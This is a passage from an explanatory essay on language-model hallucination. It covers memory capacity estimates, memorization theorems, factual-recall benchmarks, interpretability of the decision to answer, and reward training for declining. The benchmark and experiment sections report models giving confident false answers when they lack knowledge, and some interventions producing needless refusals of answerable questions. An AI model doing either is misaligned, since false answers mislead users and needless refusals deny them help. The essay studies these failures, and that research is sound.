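Two further results are more consistent with a limit on storage. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than the number used for each token, in line with what Allen-Zhu and Li found. Newer models also recalled hardly more than older ones of the same size. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, which was not statistically different from zero. The gain would have been 1.29 points a month if factual recall had improved as fast as general ability per parameter.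 Better training methods have thus done little to improve recall of obscure facts, but Li did not control for the amount of training text or how often it stated each fact.

Frequency mattered as well as size. For 78 questions about entities with English Wikipedia pages, recall correlated with page views at 0.77. For the most prominent entities, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47%, presumably because few texts that mention a famous bridge also give its opening date. But models would recall frequent facts better whether the limit was exposure or space. Frequent facts get more exposures, and, according to work that Xu and colleagues cite, a model short of space prioritizes them.

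### A model with one trillion parameters

At 2 bits each, a trillion parameters can hold 2 trillion bits. Suppose each fact takes 3.3 bits to specify one of ten possible answers and 10 bits to reject all but about one false candidate in 1,000. The model then has room for about 150 billion facts, ten times the number of triples in Wikidata. The next table makes the assumptions less favourable one at a time, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above.

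| Assumption | Facts that fit | Compared with Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits per parameter, 13.3 bits per fact | 150 billion | 10 times as many |
| 1 bit per parameter, as after 100 exposures | 75 billion | 5 times as many |
| 40 bits per fact, for answers chosen from a billion possibilities | 25 billion | 1.7 times as many |
| A further 20-fold loss from unhelpful training text | 1.25 billion | 8% as many |

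Most of these inputs are guesses. The figure of 2 bits per parameter comes from experiments on models with at most half a billion parameters, and a model 2,000 times larger may behave differently. The 3.3 bits comes from an invented example with ten answers, and the 10 bits depends on how many false claims we accept. The estimate also assumes that every parameter stores unrelated facts, though language and reasoning also need parameters. The 20-fold loss comes from a single mixture of training text that Allen-Zhu and Li tested on small models.

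Even so, the first row leaves a lot of room. By the same method, a birthday takes 18.5 bits, so the birthdays of all 8 billion people alive would take up about 7% of the model's memory. The model still wouldn't learn most of them, because they don't appear in its training text.

### Space, repetition and allocation

A similar estimate shows how many facts the training text can teach. Suppose the text has 10 trillion words and, generously, states one fact every ten words. That makes a trillion statements, enough to give 10 billion facts 100 exposures each. At 1 bit per parameter, the trillion-parameter model has room for 75 billion facts. With 1,000 exposures per fact, the text can teach only 1 billion facts, while the model has room for 150 billion. In both cases, the model has room for many more facts than the text can teach. Real text would teach even fewer, because it repeats famous facts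 millions of times and most others only a few times.

Small models are limited by their capacity rather than by their training text. At 1 bit per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters has room for about 75 million facts, far fewer than the same text could supply. With 100 exposures per fact, the two limits are equal at about 130 billion parameters. Many open models are smaller than this, which may help explain why Li found so little improvement over time at a fixed size.

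The least certain input is how many exposures a very large model needs to learn a fact. If ten were enough, the text could teach 100 billion facts, and the model's capacity would be about as tight a limit as repetition.

The way training allocates a model's capacity can tighten either limit. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven eighths of the training text described 100 million other people, who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them. With 100 exposures of each useful fact, the model stored 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without this extra text. The model learned almost nothing from the extra text, so that text had not filled the weights. Putting a special marker at the start of each useful passage reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold without adding parameters or exposures. With the extra text, no marker and 1,000 exposures of each useful fact,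 the model stored only 1.3 times less than it did with 100 exposures and no extra text.

How many facts a model retains also depends on the order and mix of its training data. One of Lu and colleagues' models memorized 76% of a set of book authors when it trained on them alone, but kept none of them after training on the longitudes of companies. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) show in *Cram Less to Fit More* that when the facts in the training data contain more information than a model can hold, its accuracy falls below what its capacity would allow. The shortfall is worse when some facts are much more frequent than others. They propose removing some facts from the training data so that the model learns the rest better.

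The largest models, then, probably fail to learn rare facts mainly because training text repeats them too seldom. Poor allocation of capacity makes this worse, and total capacity is the least restrictive of the three limits. Results on well-documented facts also suggest that capacity is not the main obstacle. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave models the Wikipedia text leading up to a fact and asked them to supply the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 supplied 95% to 98% of 2,150 facts, and did only a few percentage points worse on obscure facts than on popular ones. But training text probably repeats even an obscure Wikipedia fact more often than a stranger's birthday.

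The memory theorems apply whatever causes the shortage, but the remedy depends on the cause. If a trillion-parameter model has learned too little about rare facts, repeating those facts in training or choosing better training text may reduce its errors more than adding parameters would.

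## Do general rules crowd out individual facts?

A language model stores general rules, such as those of grammar and arithmetic, in the same weights as individual facts. Guo and Li argue that the rules take up so much of this memory that little remains for random facts. If they are right, even a trillion-parameter model might have little room for strangers' birthdays. Their argument draws on theories that link good performance on new data with storing little about the training data. But other theorems show that a learner must memorize rare examples to be accurate.

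### Why rare examples are worth memorizing

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explained why a learner should memorize examples that look useless. Suppose a program learns to name insects from 1,000 labelled photographs, and one photograph of a species is enough to recognise that species again. Of all insect photographs, 60% show common species, 20% show 200 uncommon species (one in 1,000 photographs for each species), and 20% show 20,000 rare species (one in 100,000 for each).

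On average, about 272 species appear exactly once in the training set, of which 74 are uncommon and 198 are rare. Remembering the 74 uncommon species raises accuracy on new photographs by 7.4 percentage points, while remembering the 198 rare ones adds only 0.2 points. But the program cannot tell from a single photograph whether a species is uncommon or rare, so it has to memorize all 272 to keep the 74 useful ones.

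Feldman's theorem generalizes this. Let τ be the expected share of new data that comes from a single category seen exactly once in training. A learner's error rate exceeds the lowest achievable rate by at least τ times the number of once-seen examples it gets wrong. In the insect example, τ is about 0.00028, and ignoring all 272 species adds 7.6 points to the error rate. Feldman's example has 50,000 training examples, 50,000 categories and ten possible labels, and each category's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones in their category. A learner that does not memorize them has an error rate about 7 points above the lowest possible rate, which is about 15%.

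Some evidence comes from image classifiers trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect a model. Feldman cites accuracies on handwritten digits of 98% with privacy and 99.2% without it. On house numbers, the accuracies were 82.7% with privacy and 92.8% without it. The private models mostly fail on unusual images. However, privacy methods also add noise to training, which could lower accuracy for other reasons. In a more direct test, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing memorized examples from the training set made image classifiers significantly less accurate.

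The theorem gives a reason to memorize only if enough categories have a frequency of around one in n, where n is the number of training examples. If nearly all the categories that appear once in the training data are far rarer than that, forgetting them hardly changes average accuracy. A birthday that appears once in ten trillion words may be that rare, in which case a model can forget a great many such birthdays and still predict text almost as well.

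### Storing details that turn out not to matter

A learner may have to store much more than a category's label to recognise that category again. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) studied items with many yes-or-no features. Each category fixes a few features, and the others are random for every item. With 1,000 categories and 10,000 features, the formula in their proof gives roughly 350 fixed features per category. A learner that has seen only one item from a category cannot tell which 350 are fixed, so it has to store information about all 10,000.

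They prove that any learner close to the best possible accuracy on such tasks must store a constant fraction of all the information in its training set. Much of what it stores is irrelevant to the task. A learner given the fixed features could store far less. It could record 20 of them per category, since an item from another category would match all 20 only about once in a million times. At about 14 bits per feature, that is fewer than 300 bits per category instead of about 10,000.

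Brown and colleagues also trained small classifiers on artificial data of this kind. By querying the classifiers, they recovered on average over 97% of the bits of training examples that had appeared only once. Commercial models keep incidental details too. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) cites an estimate that attackers could extract at least 0.85% of the training data of a 2023 version of ChatGPT, including personal addresses.

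More data reduces the need to store such details. Feldman and colleagues measure excess memorization, the information a model contains about its training examples beyond what it contains about their source. For items with d features and n examples per category, the minimum excess memorization falls roughly in proportion to d/n in one task and to d/4ⁿ in a second task, where the features are fixed. Going from one example to five therefore divides the minimum by about 5 in the first task and about 256 in the second. The minimum can fall so steeply in the second task because a learner can discard any feature on which two examples of a category differ.

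Excess memorization does not include facts about the world. A birthday takes 8.5 bits to store however many biographies mention it. But extra biographies make it unnecessary to store their exact wording, so repetition can free memory for other facts.

These theorems concern simplified tasks with independent categories, and Brown and colleagues match the number of categories to the number of examples so that many categories appear only once. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), calls it unclear how far the results apply to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorizing rare examples can also help a model combine their features in new ways.

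### Theories that favour storing little

An older tradition links generalization (good performance on new data) to storing little about the training set. Under the minimum description length principle, the best model is the one that allows the shortest combined description of the model and the data. Other theories limit how far training may move the weights from a starting distribution, or how much mutual information the weights may share with the data.

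Xu and colleagues prove a bound of this type in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*. Take 2n examples and train a model on a random half of them. Let I be the number of bits that the model's losses on all 2n examples reveal about which half it trained on. If each loss lies between 0 and 1, then

gap ≤ √(1.39 × I / n)

where the gap is the difference between the average loss on new data and on the training data. With a million training examples and 7,200 bits, the gap is at most 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

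Two programs for the insect example illustrate the difference between a small gap and a low error rate. Both recognise the common species and every species they have seen more than once.

| Program | Error on training photographs | Error on new photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizes species seen once | 0% | 27% | 27 points |
| Ignores species seen once | 27% | 35% | 8 points |

The program that memorizes more makes fewer errors on new photographs, even though its gap is three times as large. The bound is therefore compatible with Feldman's theorem, because the bound limits the gap and the theorem concerns the error rate.

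The bound also works in only one direction. A model that stores little information must have a small gap, but a small gap does not show that the model stores little, because the quantity I measures only the information that can be inferred from the losses, and the weights may hold much more.

### From generalization theory to a small memory budget

Guo and Li use these theories in an appendix to argue that the budget for random facts is "orders of magnitude smaller than the raw parameter count". They begin with the fact that weights cannot hold more information about the world than they hold about the training data. Common training methods, such as stopping early or penalising large weights, should keep that information low wherever this does not raise the training loss much. What remains must then serve both for rules, Θ, and for random facts, K:

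I(W;K) ≤ I(W;K,Θ) − I(W;Θ)

The left side is the memory budget for random facts. The right side is all the information the weights hold about the world, minus the part about rules. They also argue that models learn rules before random facts during training because rules reduce the loss more.

The inequality is correct, but it only sets an upper limit on the bits left for random facts. Suppose a model's weights hold 2 trillion bits about the world. If rules take up 100 billion of them, the limit is 1.9 trillion bits. If rules take up 1.99 trillion, the limit is 10 billion bits, enough for about 540 million birthdays at 18.5 bits each. Guo and Li measured neither the total nor the share that goes to rules, so they have not shown that little capacity remains for random facts.

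The claim about training methods is also uncertain, and Guo and Li qualify its main consequence with "If this line of reasoning is correct". Good performance on new data is not evidence that a model stores little information, because the generalization bounds do not support that inference. Given their exception for the training loss, the argument is more plausible for facts that appear only a few times in the training text. Forgetting a fact that the text repeats thousands of times raises the loss noticeably, so these methods do little to make a model forget it.

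Their own experiments show that networks can fill their weights with random data. When memorizing was the only task, they estimated that the networks stored close to 2 bits per parameter, about as much as Allen-Zhu and Li found. A language model has many other things to learn, so we cannot infer from this figure how much capacity it has left for facts. But if it stores far less factual information than this figure would allow, the cause must be competition between tasks or too little training on each fact, rather than a general inability to memorize.

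### One budget for rules, facts and the training sample

Xu and colleagues describe the competition more exactly. In their setting, some facts are atomic, which means that no rule yields them, and the rules derive composite facts from the atomic ones. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a rule about grandmothers yields the composite fact that Carol is Alice's grandmother. The training set S is a random selection of the true statements. Let B stand for the atomic facts and T for the record of which true statements happened to be in the training set. Then

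I(W;S) = I(W;Θ) + I(W;B|Θ) + I(W;T|Θ,B)

The first term measures what the weights hold about the rules, the second what they hold about the atomic facts for someone who knows the rules, and the third what they hold about the choice of training examples. The third term is closely related to the excess memorization of Feldman and colleagues. The second term can be larger than the budget in Guo and Li's inequality because it also counts facts that can be read from the weights only by using the rules.

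From this identity, Xu and colleagues derive a bound for a model that accepts every atomic fact. When atomic facts are rare among plausible claims,

C_rule + C_gen + n log₂(1/f) ≤ C

Here C is the total budget in bits, n is now the number of atomic facts, and f is the false-positive rate on atomic claims. C_rule is the least information needed to identify the right rules. Its formula is the rate-distortion function for K equally likely answers, with K replaced by the number of possible rule systems. C_gen is the least information about the training sample that is compatible with the model's generalization gap, found by rearranging a bound like the one above to solve for the information. The remaining term is the number of bits needed by a filter that never rejects a fact.

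Suppose the budget is 10 million bits, there are a million atomic facts, and identifying the rules takes 2 million bits. If the model trains on 10 million of 20 million true statements and has a gap of 10 percentage points, C_gen is about 72,000 bits.

| What the budget must cover | Bits left per atomic fact | Minimum false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts only | 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Atomic facts and rules | 8 | 1 in 256 |
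| Atomic facts, rules and the least record of the sample | 7.93 | 1 in 244 |

Learning the rules quadruples the minimum false-positive rate. The record of the sample adds little, although a real model could hold a far larger record than its gap implies.

This comparison leaves out the memory that rules save. Suppose each atomic fact determines ten answers, as in the example of Wang and colleagues. Without the rules, the model would have to store the 10 million answers as separate facts, with 1 bit for each, and would accept at least half of the false claims about them. With the rules, it needs to store only the atomic facts and has 8 bits for each. Rules therefore can free far more memory than they use, although they still crowd out facts that they do not explain.

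Competition can arise even without a limit on bits. Xu and colleagues analyse a model that represents all facts as points on a line and learns a single number, the centre of a bell curve of fixed width. The model accepts every claim within a certain distance of that centre. Suppose the curve has a standard deviation of 1, the atomic facts cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the composite facts cluster around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.14. If the model only has to accept 90% of the atomic facts, it also accepts about 13% of non-facts. If it has to accept 90% of both kinds of fact, it accepts at least 49% of non-facts, whatever the mix of training data. A single real number could in principle encode unlimited information, so the competition comes from the form of the model and not from a lack of memory.

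### Rules and facts in small knowledge graphs

To test for competition in neural networks, Xu and colleagues built artificial knowledge graphs, in which relations link pairs of entities. Each central entity has several incoming and outgoing links. A rule combines one type of incoming link with one type of outgoing link, so 64 types of each give 4,096 rules. They trained Transformers with 0.66 million to 18.4 million parameters on three-token statements: an entity, a relation and a second entity.

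The training set always contained every atomic fact (24,704 in the main experiments). To measure false positives at full recall, Xu and colleagues set the acceptance threshold at the lowest probability that a model gave to the correct ending of any true statement, atomic or composite. They then counted the wrong endings for atomic facts whose probability was at or above this threshold.

One experiment kept the 4,096 rules and varied the share of composite facts in the training set from 25% to 95%. Small and medium-sized models generally had few false positives only at intermediate shares. Larger models were less sensitive to this share. In a smaller graph with 1,024 rules, the larger models also had both few false positives and nearly perfect accuracy on composite facts absent from training.

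Another experiment used equal numbers of atomic and composite facts and compared 16, 256 and 6,400 rules. Models of the same size generally accepted more false atomic claims when there were 6,400 rules, though using larger models eased the problem. Xu and colleagues attribute the increase to the memory that the additional rules need.

The design allows other explanations. Training includes 24,704 composite facts, so each rule has about 1,544 examples when there are 16 rules but about four when there are 6,400. A model that cannot learn a rule from four examples may memorize the composite facts one by one, which takes more memory than storing the rule. The threshold also depends on the composite facts. If a model learns one of them badly, the threshold falls for every claim, and more false atomic claims pass even if the model remembers the atomic facts as well as before.

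Lack of capacity is not an obvious cause either. Each atomic fact ends in one of 32,768 entities, so the endings of all 24,704 facts contain at most about 370,000 bits, and the 6,400 rules take roughly another 80,000 to specify. At 2 bits per parameter, the smallest model could hold about 1.3 million bits. Models may store much less than that in practice, but the comparison suggests that both their size and how well they learned mattered. Xu and colleagues call the evidence qualitative and say they did not measure the separate terms of their decomposition.

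### What training stores first

Guo and Li base their claim that rules come first largely on *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan and colleagues, 2025). Guo and Li say the paper showed, in theory and in experiments, that language models learn widespread patterns of syntax before rarer facts. This order depends on how often something occurs, not on whether it is a rule.

Storing a birthday takes 8.5 bits and saves 8.5 bits of log-loss each time the date appears in the training text, so each bit of memory saves one bit of loss per appearance. A rule that takes 1,000 bits to store and saves a tenth of a bit in each of 10 million sentences would save a million bits of loss, or 1,000 per bit of memory. To minimize loss, a model with limited memory should store this rule after a birthday that appears 2,000 times but before one that appears 500 times. A famous person's birthday can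 therefore take priority over the grammar of a rare language.

The same reasoning explains how a small change in the training data can have a large effect. Suppose a million birthdays each appear 500 times, and every other use of memory reduces loss by at least 600 bits per bit stored. The model then does best to store none of the birthdays. If each birthday appears 700 times instead, storing it reduces loss by more than the least valuable of the other uses, and the model should store many birthdays at once. Gu and colleagues found such abrupt shifts in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025), which Xu and colleagues summarise. When Gu's team mixed random facts with a more complex source of data, how the model divided its memory between the two could change suddenly as the proportions changed.

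Real training does not divide memory perfectly. An ideal learner would ignore surplus facts by itself, but Ye and colleagues improved memorization by removing some of them from the training data. Some of the memory that seems to go to other material instead of random facts may therefore just be used poorly in training.

Conklin and colleagues, who measured network activity rather than stored facts, also compared models with an ideal of compression. By their measure, an ideally compressed model keeps only the information that helps with prediction, so its activity carries as much information about the text to come as about the preceding text. Open models from several developers clustered near this limit. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 came close to it, but the 1-billion-parameter version did not reach it and drifted slowly away late in training.

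Across 47 models, those nearer the limit scored higher on six benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.52. The relationship also held for benchmarks of factual knowledge. This counts against the idea that models generally lose facts as they compress better, although a correlation between finished models does not show what caused the higher scores. The benchmarks also mostly cover academic subjects and reasoning, where knowledge follows more patterns and appears in more documents than a fact such as a stranger's birthday.

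## Do the errors of current models come from lack of memory?

A finished model gives a false answer when it fails to produce the right one and replies anyway. The failure could come from lack of memory, gaps in the training text, or trouble recalling a fact that the weights hold. The incentives that Kalai and colleagues describe affect whether the model then replies or declines. Tests of deployed models can measure the failure and the choice to reply separately.

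### What each explanation predicts

The explanations predict different results when a developer changes one thing about a model and keeps the rest the same.

| Change | If memory is short | If the training text lacks the facts | If incentives favour guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger model, same training text | More right answers about rare facts | No gain on facts the text never states | Little change in how readily the model guesses |
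| More mentions of rare facts, same size | Gains on those facts, losses on others | Gains on those facts, no losses elsewhere | Little change in how readily the model guesses |
| New scoring or instructions, same knowledge | No more right answers | No more right answers | Fewer wrong answers, more refusals |

All three explanations can be true at once. The first two both predict errors on rare facts, so finding such errors does not favour either. Researchers would need training runs that vary model size and training text independently to tell them apart, and outsiders usually know neither for the leading models. The third explanation is easier to test, because an experimenter can change the instructions without knowing the training text.

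However, a model also needs memory to keep track of which facts it has stored, so a severe shortage of memory could make it worse at deciding when to decline to answer.

### How testers count false answers

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of factual recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. They work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks language models. An automated question writer drew the questions from academic and industry sources. The firm released a revised version in October 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines its three measures as follows:

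- accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly;
- the hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of wrong answers, partly right answers and refusals together;
- the net score rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals, so that a model with equal numbers of right and wrong answers scores 0.

The hallucination rate therefore covers only the questions a model did not get right. By this definition, o4-mini got 75% of the SimpleQA questions wrong and has a hallucination rate of 99%. The more cautious gpt-5-thinking-mini has a rate of 33%.

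The hallucination rate is the share of false answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all questions. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark. It Also Hallucinates More Than Any Competitor* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%. GPT-5.5 therefore gave false answers to 86% of the remaining 43% of questions, which is about 37% of all questions, or 0.65 false answers for every right one. The article instead divides 86% by 57% to get 1.51 false answers for every right one, which treats both figures as shares of all questions.

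The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves, so it means little without the model's accuracy. Suppose a model answers 68 of 100 questions correctly, gets 22 wrong and declines 10, for a rate of 22/32, or 69%. If further training teaches it the answers to five of the questions it used to decline, the rate rises to 22/27, or 81%, although it still gets only 22 wrong.

### The leading models in late 2026

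At the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the revised test, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. The table also includes two models from earlier in the year, which were tested on the original version. Artificial Analysis does not give every figure for every model, so some entries are calculated from the others using the definitions above. Entries are percentages of all questions, except in the last two columns, and one row adds up to 101 because of rounding.

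| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 23 | 22 | 50% | 32 |

OpenAI's newest models, released in November, guess more often than Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and ranks Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2. If Astra answers 68% of the questions correctly, as Fable 5.1 did, a 59% hallucination rate means it answers about 19% of all questions incorrectly.

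The choice between Fable 5.1 and Carbon depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. In every hundred questions, Fable gets about 9 more right than Carbon and about 17 more wrong. Fable scores higher if there is no penalty, but Carbon leads by 8 points if the penalty is one point. With a penalty of three points, which corresponds to a confidence target of 75%, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable about 2.

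In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis recorded accuracies for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that differed by only two percentage points, yet GPT-5.5 gave roughly 14 more false answers per hundred questions. A difference in how much the models know can hardly explain this gap, so the cause must lie mainly in what each model does when it doesn't know the answer.

A very small model is an even clearer case. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, with about 1 billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate on the original test, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. Its rate was 1%, so it was wrong on at most 1% of all questions. A model that declines nearly every question would get the same rate, so the rate alone does not measure how useful this one is. But it does show that a real network with little memory can avoid false answers, as the theory of codes with blanks allows.

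Carbon shows that the same is possible at a useful level of knowledge. On a test made up largely of specialist facts, about 93% of its definite answers were right. Keeping track of which facts it knows evidently did not use up its memory. Its sibling Gemini 4 Argon was more cautious, with a hallucination rate of 4%. Argon's net score was no higher than Fable's 46, so Argon's accuracy was at most about 49%. The published figures could mean either that Carbon knows more than Argon or that Argon declines questions it could have answered.

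### Size, training text and missing answers

Accuracy is the measure to check for signs of limited memory, because it doesn't depend on whether a model declines or answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy. The firm suggested that the reason might be the model's size, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters, and the amount of computation spent on pretraining. These are two separate explanations, since more parameters provide more memory, while more computation usually means more training text, more passes through it, or both.

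The best accuracy on the original questions rose from 57% in April 2026 to 67% in September. Larger models may account for some of the increase, because Li found with similar questions that newer models recall hardly more obscure facts than older models of the same size. But the rise could equally reflect training text that covers specialist subjects better, and developers did not publish the sizes or training texts of these models.

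When the test launched, models from three different laboratories led across its six subject areas. If size alone determined performance, the largest model would have led in all six, so the result suggests differences in training text. But the ranking used the net score, so a model could also have led a subject by declining to answer more readily, without knowing more.

Another recent test, HLE-Diamond, separates facts from reasoning. It is a 1,000-question revision of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, and half of its questions mainly require knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both got 78% of the reasoning questions right, but only 58% and 50% of the knowledge questions, respectively. One would expect this gap if general methods improve faster than stores of unrelated facts, although the knowledge questions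 might simply be harder. The gap is equally consistent with a shortage of memory and a shortage of training text on obscure subjects.

Missing evidence is the hardest explanation to check on a commercial model. Testing it requires knowing which facts the training text states once or never, and nobody outside the developer can count the mentions. The benchmark's questions come from published sources, so most of the answers appear in some text, but a developer's training set may contain that text many times, once, or not at all. A trillion-parameter model is estimated to have room for far more facts than ordinary text can teach. This makes missing or rare evidence the likelier explanation for the largest models, but the benchmark cannot confirm the estimate.

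Leaked questions are a less serious worry. Across 86 models, net scores averaged only 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. Models that had memorized the public questions would have scored higher on them.

### Facts that a model holds but does not recall

A model can fail to answer a question even when its weights contain the answer. To detect this, a researcher needs to test the same fact in at least two ways. One test asks for the fact directly, and the other makes it as easy as possible to produce, for instance by supplying the text that usually precedes it. A model that fails both tests probably never stored the fact or has lost it. If it passes only the easier test, it has stored the fact but cannot retrieve it from an ordinary question.

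Calderon and colleagues built their study around this distinction. The strongest models they tested could supply nearly all of the Wikipedia facts in the test when given the preceding text. The researchers concluded that these models' main obstacle was failing to recall facts, especially obscure ones, and that reasoning before answering recovered some of them. A larger memory would not directly help with facts the models store but fail to recall, since the weights already hold the answer.

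Supplying the preceding text may lead to an overestimate of how much a model has stored. If a passage describes a bridge's style, its engineer and the events around it, those details narrow down the opening date, so a model might infer part of the answer rather than recall it.

Experiments with invented facts avoid this problem because nothing in the context reveals the answer. The models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on a single wording for each person could hardly use the facts they had stored. Wang and colleagues found a milder version of this failure with random digits, where models did worse on rephrased questions. These experiments show that a model can store a fact and still fail to recall it, but they don't measure how often this happens in commercial models.

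Beyond a certain point, more reasoning seems to help little with recalling the hardest facts. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly at its second-highest effort setting and 68% at its highest. The comparison would be more informative if it included the same model with no reasoning.

### Inside the decision to answer

If a model's internal activity shows signs that a question has no answer, and the model answers anyway, the error is not caused by a failure of storage or recall. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used three sets of questions. The first has questions with no definite answer, the second pairs questions with passages that may not contain the answer, and the third has questions that require several documents, one of which is missing when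 the question is unanswerable.

Before a model writes its first token, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that would begin a refusal, such as the start of "Don't know". They call this difference the commit-abstain margin, and a positive margin means that the model favours answering. The sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or refused in 97.6% of cases.

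When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the margin was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time, against 50% by chance. The model computes the margin from its internal activity, so this activity must carry some information about whether the question has an answer. Even so, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for one Qwen model to 41% for one Gemma model.

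To find the parts of the network responsible, the researchers gave each component an adjustable gate that could turn its output down or off. They trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions as widely as possible, then added pressure to open every gate in one run and close every gate in another. Most gates opened or closed accordingly. Those that didn't belonged to the components that affect the decision, typically about 5% of the total.

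Components that favour answering were more common in the earlier layers, and those that favour declining acted mostly in the last fifth of the network. When the model gave a false answer, the late push towards declining was too weak to reverse the earlier push towards answering. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe the fault as one of control rather than knowledge.

Their interventions support this account and also show its limits.

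| Intervention | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Strengthen the components that favour declining | 19.7% | 41.5% |
| Strengthen the components that favour answering | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Let a small trained network decide | about 24.5% | 12.7% |

Strengthening the components that favour declining removed a third of the false answers, but it also raised the refusal rate on questions the models should have answered by nearly ten percentage points. The models declined more readily without getting better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In the last row, a small network that read the contributions of the chosen components raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4%, mostly by reducing needless refusals. If there were equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as the figures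 without intervention imply, the reported accuracy means that false answers fell only from 29.6% to about 24.5%.

So the models held information about whether questions were answerable that they failed to use in their own decisions. But a question nobody can answer differs from one whose answer the model has forgotten. A model can learn general signs that a question is unanswerable, such as a false premise, but these signs do not identify which birthdays it has forgotten. Nguyen and colleagues state that their study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions, so it cannot show that the same adjustment would help with those errors.

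They do cite other researchers who found circuits that recognise known entities and traced some hallucinations to misfires of those circuits. These misfires could happen if a model used the familiarity of a name as a rough rule for when to answer.

### Rewarding a model for declining

If the incentive explanation is right, changing the reward should change how often a model guesses. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in training in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, unlike the open-rubric study by Kalai and colleagues. They trained two small models with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded replies more likely. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1, and "I don't know" earned a reward that was fixed within each run but varied between runs.

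If the reward for declining is r, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only when the chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. The next table gives this threshold and the results for Qwen-3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Each question had four possible answers and an option to decline.

| Reward for declining | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Declined |
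|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

The model responded as the theory predicts. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so with a reward of −0.5 for declining, declining never has a better expected score than guessing, and the model never declined. Each increase in the reward produced more refusals and fewer wrong answers.

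Training reduced right answers as well as wrong ones. The untrained model, with no option to decline, got 67.5% right and 32.5% wrong. Training with the highest reward reduced wrong answers by 22 percentage points and right answers by 19.5. Declining doesn't explain all of the loss in right answers, since the model trained with a reward of −0.5 answered every question and got only 60.6% right.

A fairer baseline is the untrained model with the option to decline, which got 65.4% right and 27.3% wrong. Training reduced wrong answers by 17 percentage points and right answers by about the same amount. If each right answer earns a point and each error loses one, the model did no better than before. But 82% of the answers it gave were right, up from 71%. That share would not have changed if the model had declined at random, so it had some ability to pick out its weaker answers. Whether the trade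 is worthwhile depends on how much worse an error is than a refusal.

The second model, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B, switched more abruptly from answering questions to declining them. It declined 7% of the questions when the reward for declining was −0.25, 78% when it was 0, and all of them when it was 0.3. It answered fewer than half of the questions correctly to begin with, so declining everything earned more than answering everything.

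Reward alone did not teach Granite to decline open-ended mathematics problems. Before training, it almost never replied "I don't know" to them, so there were hardly any such replies to reward. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 34%, but only because the model solved more problems. Jha and colleagues then taught a version to decline by training it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers, before applying the reward. This version declined 39% of the problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. That was 8 percentage points fewer wrong answers than with reward alone, but also 31 points fewer right ones.

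The test sets had only about 100 questions, so chance alone could move many of these figures by several points, but the large shifts are well beyond that. They show that reward can control how often a small model guesses, which supports the incentive explanation. They also show that a cautious model gives fewer right answers unless it can identify its own errors well.

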